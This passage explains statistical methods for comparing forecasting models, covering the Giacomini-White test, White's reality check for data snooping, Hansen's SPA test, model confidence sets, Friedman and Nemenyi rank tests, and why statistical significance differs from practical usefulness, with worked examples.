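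Clark and West's test suits a researcher who wants to know whether humidity contains any useful information. A company wants better forecasts, so estimation noise should count against the larger model. In 2006, Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test for choosing between forecasting methods that treats estimation as part of each method. It applies when the analyst refits both methods on a fixed-length window, such as the last 365 days. Because the window does not grow, the estimates do not converge, and even nested methods keep producing different forecasts.

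Giacomini and White's basic test uses the same statistic as Diebold and Mariano's, but its hypothesis is that the two methods, estimated with this window and with their estimation error included, have the same expected penalty in every period. If the smaller model has an MSE of 400 and the larger one has 410, the smaller model is ahead, and the test makes no adjustment. A second version tests whether information known in advance, such as the season, predicts which method will do better.

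### Testing the winner against a baseline

None of these tests is valid for a model that the analyst chose because it scored best. Suppose 20 models and a baseline are all equally good, and their penalties are equally correlated. If the analyst runs a one-sided test of the best of the 20 against the baseline at the 5% level, she will find a significant improvement about a third of the time, because the 5% rate applies to a model chosen in advance. To bring the rate back to 5%, she would have to require a lead of about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.64.

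White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares data snooping to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half the recipients that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. After several months, some recipients have seen only correct forecasts.

White's reality check tests whether the best of many models beats a baseline, taking account of the search.

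1. Average each model's advantage over the baseline across the $n$ test periods, multiply by $\sqrt n$, and keep the largest value.
2. Redraw the periods in random blocks, using the same draw for every model.
3. For each model, subtract the original average advantage from the redrawn one, multiply by $\sqrt n$, and again keep the largest value.
4. Repeat the last two steps at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of redraws whose largest value exceeds the original one.

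The subtraction in step 3 removes each model's observed advantage, so the redraws show how good the luckiest model would look if none were better than the baseline. The analyst doesn't have to refit any models.

White applied the method to daily returns on the S&P 500. He fitted 3,654 regressions, one for every combination of three out of 29 technical indicators, and tested them on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. The baseline always forecast the average past return.

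| Measure | Best regression | Baseline | p-value, winner tested alone | p-value, reality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with the correct direction | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| RMSE | 0.00637 | 0.00641 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

An improvement of four percentage points in correct calls no longer looks like a real discovery after correcting for the other 3,653 regressions. The correction is smaller than it would be for unrelated models because many of the regressions made similar forecasts. It works only if the analyst includes every model tried, even those that colleagues abandoned before she started.

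Adding bad models can make the reality check less able to detect good ones. Suppose a worthless model's average advantage has a standard error ten times that of the others. Step 3 treats this model as equal to the baseline, so it often produces the largest value in the redraws. A good model then needs a lead of more than 16 of its own standard errors to pass.

Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) fixes this with two changes. It divides each model's advantage over the baseline by its standard error before taking the maximum. It also stops treating clearly worse models as equal to the baseline, so they rarely affect the result. With 758 days of data, a model counts as clearly worse if it trails the baseline by about 1.95 standard errors or more.

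In *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, Corradi and Swanson (2011) review further versions, including some that allow for estimation error. A significant result from any of these tests means that at least one model beats the baseline, but not that the winner is better than the runner-up.

### The model confidence set

Analysts often have no natural baseline and want to know which models could still be the best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a procedure for this that removes models one at a time.

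1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected penalty.
3. If the test rejects this, remove the worst model and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. The remaining models are the confidence set.

*Model Confidence Sets* (2011), the supplement to the paper, describes one way to carry out the test. The analyst subtracts the average penalty over all remaining models from each model's average penalty, divides the difference by its bootstrap standard error, and compares the largest result with its distribution in the bootstrap redraws. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the model with the largest result. An alternative statistic uses the largest standardised difference between any two models, and the three authors now recommend it because it produces smaller sets with the proper coverage.

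With enough data, a set built from tests at the 5% level contains the best model at least 95% of the time. Repeated testing does not raise the error rate, because a good model is at real risk of removal only after all the worse ones have been removed. The hypothesis that the remaining models are equally good is then true, so the procedure stops unless the test falsely rejects it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

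If 15 of 20 models remain, the data can't show which of them is best, but the 15 aren't necessarily equally good. A poor model with erratic errors may remain because its average penalty is so uncertain. The set can contain only models that the analyst included in the comparison.

Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to American inflation forecasts. In 1999, James Stock and Mark Watson had found that models based on the Phillips curve, which links inflation to economic activity, beat a forecast of no change. Two years later, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that such models hardly ever did. The two pairs had defined "no change" differently. Stock and Watson repeated the last month's inflation rate, and this forecast was never in the confidence set. Atkeson and Ohanian repeated the past year's rate, and this forecast had the lowest MSE of all in the later of the two test periods.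 Inflation hardly moved in that period, which made it the less informative of the two.

### Comparisons over many datasets

When researchers test $k$ models on $N$ datasets, they often rank the models on each dataset and use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks $R_j$ differ more than chance would explain. The statistic is

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2,$$

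where $(k+1)/2$ is the average rank to expect for every model if all are equally good. If the statistic is significant, they compare pairs of models with Nemenyi's critical difference,

$$\text{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ comes from a table and is 2.73 for five models at the 5% level. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart.

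Brigato, Morand and colleagues tested five forecasting networks on 14 datasets. Three of the networks had an average rank of 2.93, and the other two had average ranks of 3.00 and 3.21. The Friedman statistic is about 0.34, far below the 9.49 needed for significance. The largest gap between average ranks is 0.29, but the critical difference, the smallest gap that would be significant, is 1.63. A gap of that size, 0.29, would be significant only with about 460 datasets.

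Nemenyi's method is conservative because it applies one threshold to every pair. A more sensitive option is to run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair, which also uses the relative size of the differences, and correct the p-values with Holm's procedure. With five models there are ten pairs, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

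The Friedman test assumes that the datasets are independent. Near-copies, such as the four electricity-transformer datasets, violate this assumption, and so does testing one series from several cut-off dates. When Islam and Mohammed counted each customer up to eight times, once per cut-off date, the critical difference was 0.37. It rose to 0.92 when they used only one randomly chosen date per customer, although the order of the methods hardly changed.

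Average ranks also ignore how large each win was. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, propose multiplying each rank by a weight,

$$w = \frac{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}{\text{model's score}-\text{worst score}},$$

for measures where higher is better. The weight is 1 for the best model and grows as a model's score approaches the worst. The worst model itself, for which the formula would divide by zero, gets the largest of the other weights plus the largest gap between them.

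One of their invented examples has three methods and 40 datasets.

| Method | Score on datasets 1–20 | Score on datasets 21–40 | Average rank | Average weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 9.80 |

The weights separate A from B, as most people would want, but they depend heavily on the worst model. If C had scored 0.49 on the first 20 datasets, B's weight there would be 46 instead of 3.25, and its average weighted rank would rise from 3.75 to 46.5, even though A's and B's scores had not changed. A single dataset can therefore dominate the average, which ranks are meant to prevent. The paper demonstrates the method only on invented scenarios designed to expose the weakness of ordinary ranks, so it provides little evidence of how well the weights work in practice.

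### Significant differences and useful ones

With enough cases, even a tiny difference becomes significant, because the standard error shrinks as the number of cases grows. Islam and Mohammed used the same Diebold–Mariano test to compare their company's standard method with rival methods, both on total sales and on individual customers.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors pooled | 126 | 66,068 |
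| Rivals significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Rivals significantly worse | 10 | 4 |

They conclude that in a large enough panel, significance "stops carrying information". If the errors were independent, a test on 66,068 of them could detect differences about 23 times smaller than a test on 126. But sample size is only part of the explanation here. The standard method ranked second on the market total, so few rivals could have been significantly better, and 126 errors were enough to show that ten were worse.

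The customers' errors aren't independent either, because one bad month affects thousands of customers. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the loss differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 rivals were still significantly better, so the large sample hadn't created these results. However, two of the four rivals with significantly worse absolute errors had a better mean RMSSE than the standard method, so even a tiny p-value applies only to the measure tested.

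The critical difference in Nemenyi's test shrinks as a study adds series, because the formula has $N$, the number of series, in the denominator. With enough series, a gap of a hundredth of a rank would be significant. Islam and Mohammed recommend reporting the critical difference for large panels, but they mistakenly believe that the number of series doesn't affect it.

An interval for the difference, in units the company cares about, is more useful than either. In the 12-day example, the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 11.7 MWh a day. The two forecasts may be equally good, or the second may be much better, so the p-value of 0.13 is not evidence that they are equal. With hundreds of thousands of household-days, an improvement of 0.005 kWh on an MAE of 2.5 could be highly significant but too small to justify the cost of installing the new model. The company should decide before the test how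 large an improvement would justify switching, then check whether the whole interval lies above that figure.

Even a large and precisely measured difference applies only to the conditions in the test. Harvey and colleagues note about their own hypothesis that two forecasts can be equally accurate on average in one period and not in another. The variance estimate reflects only fluctuations during the test, so a low p-value can't rule out a different result after a change such as new cheap night rates.
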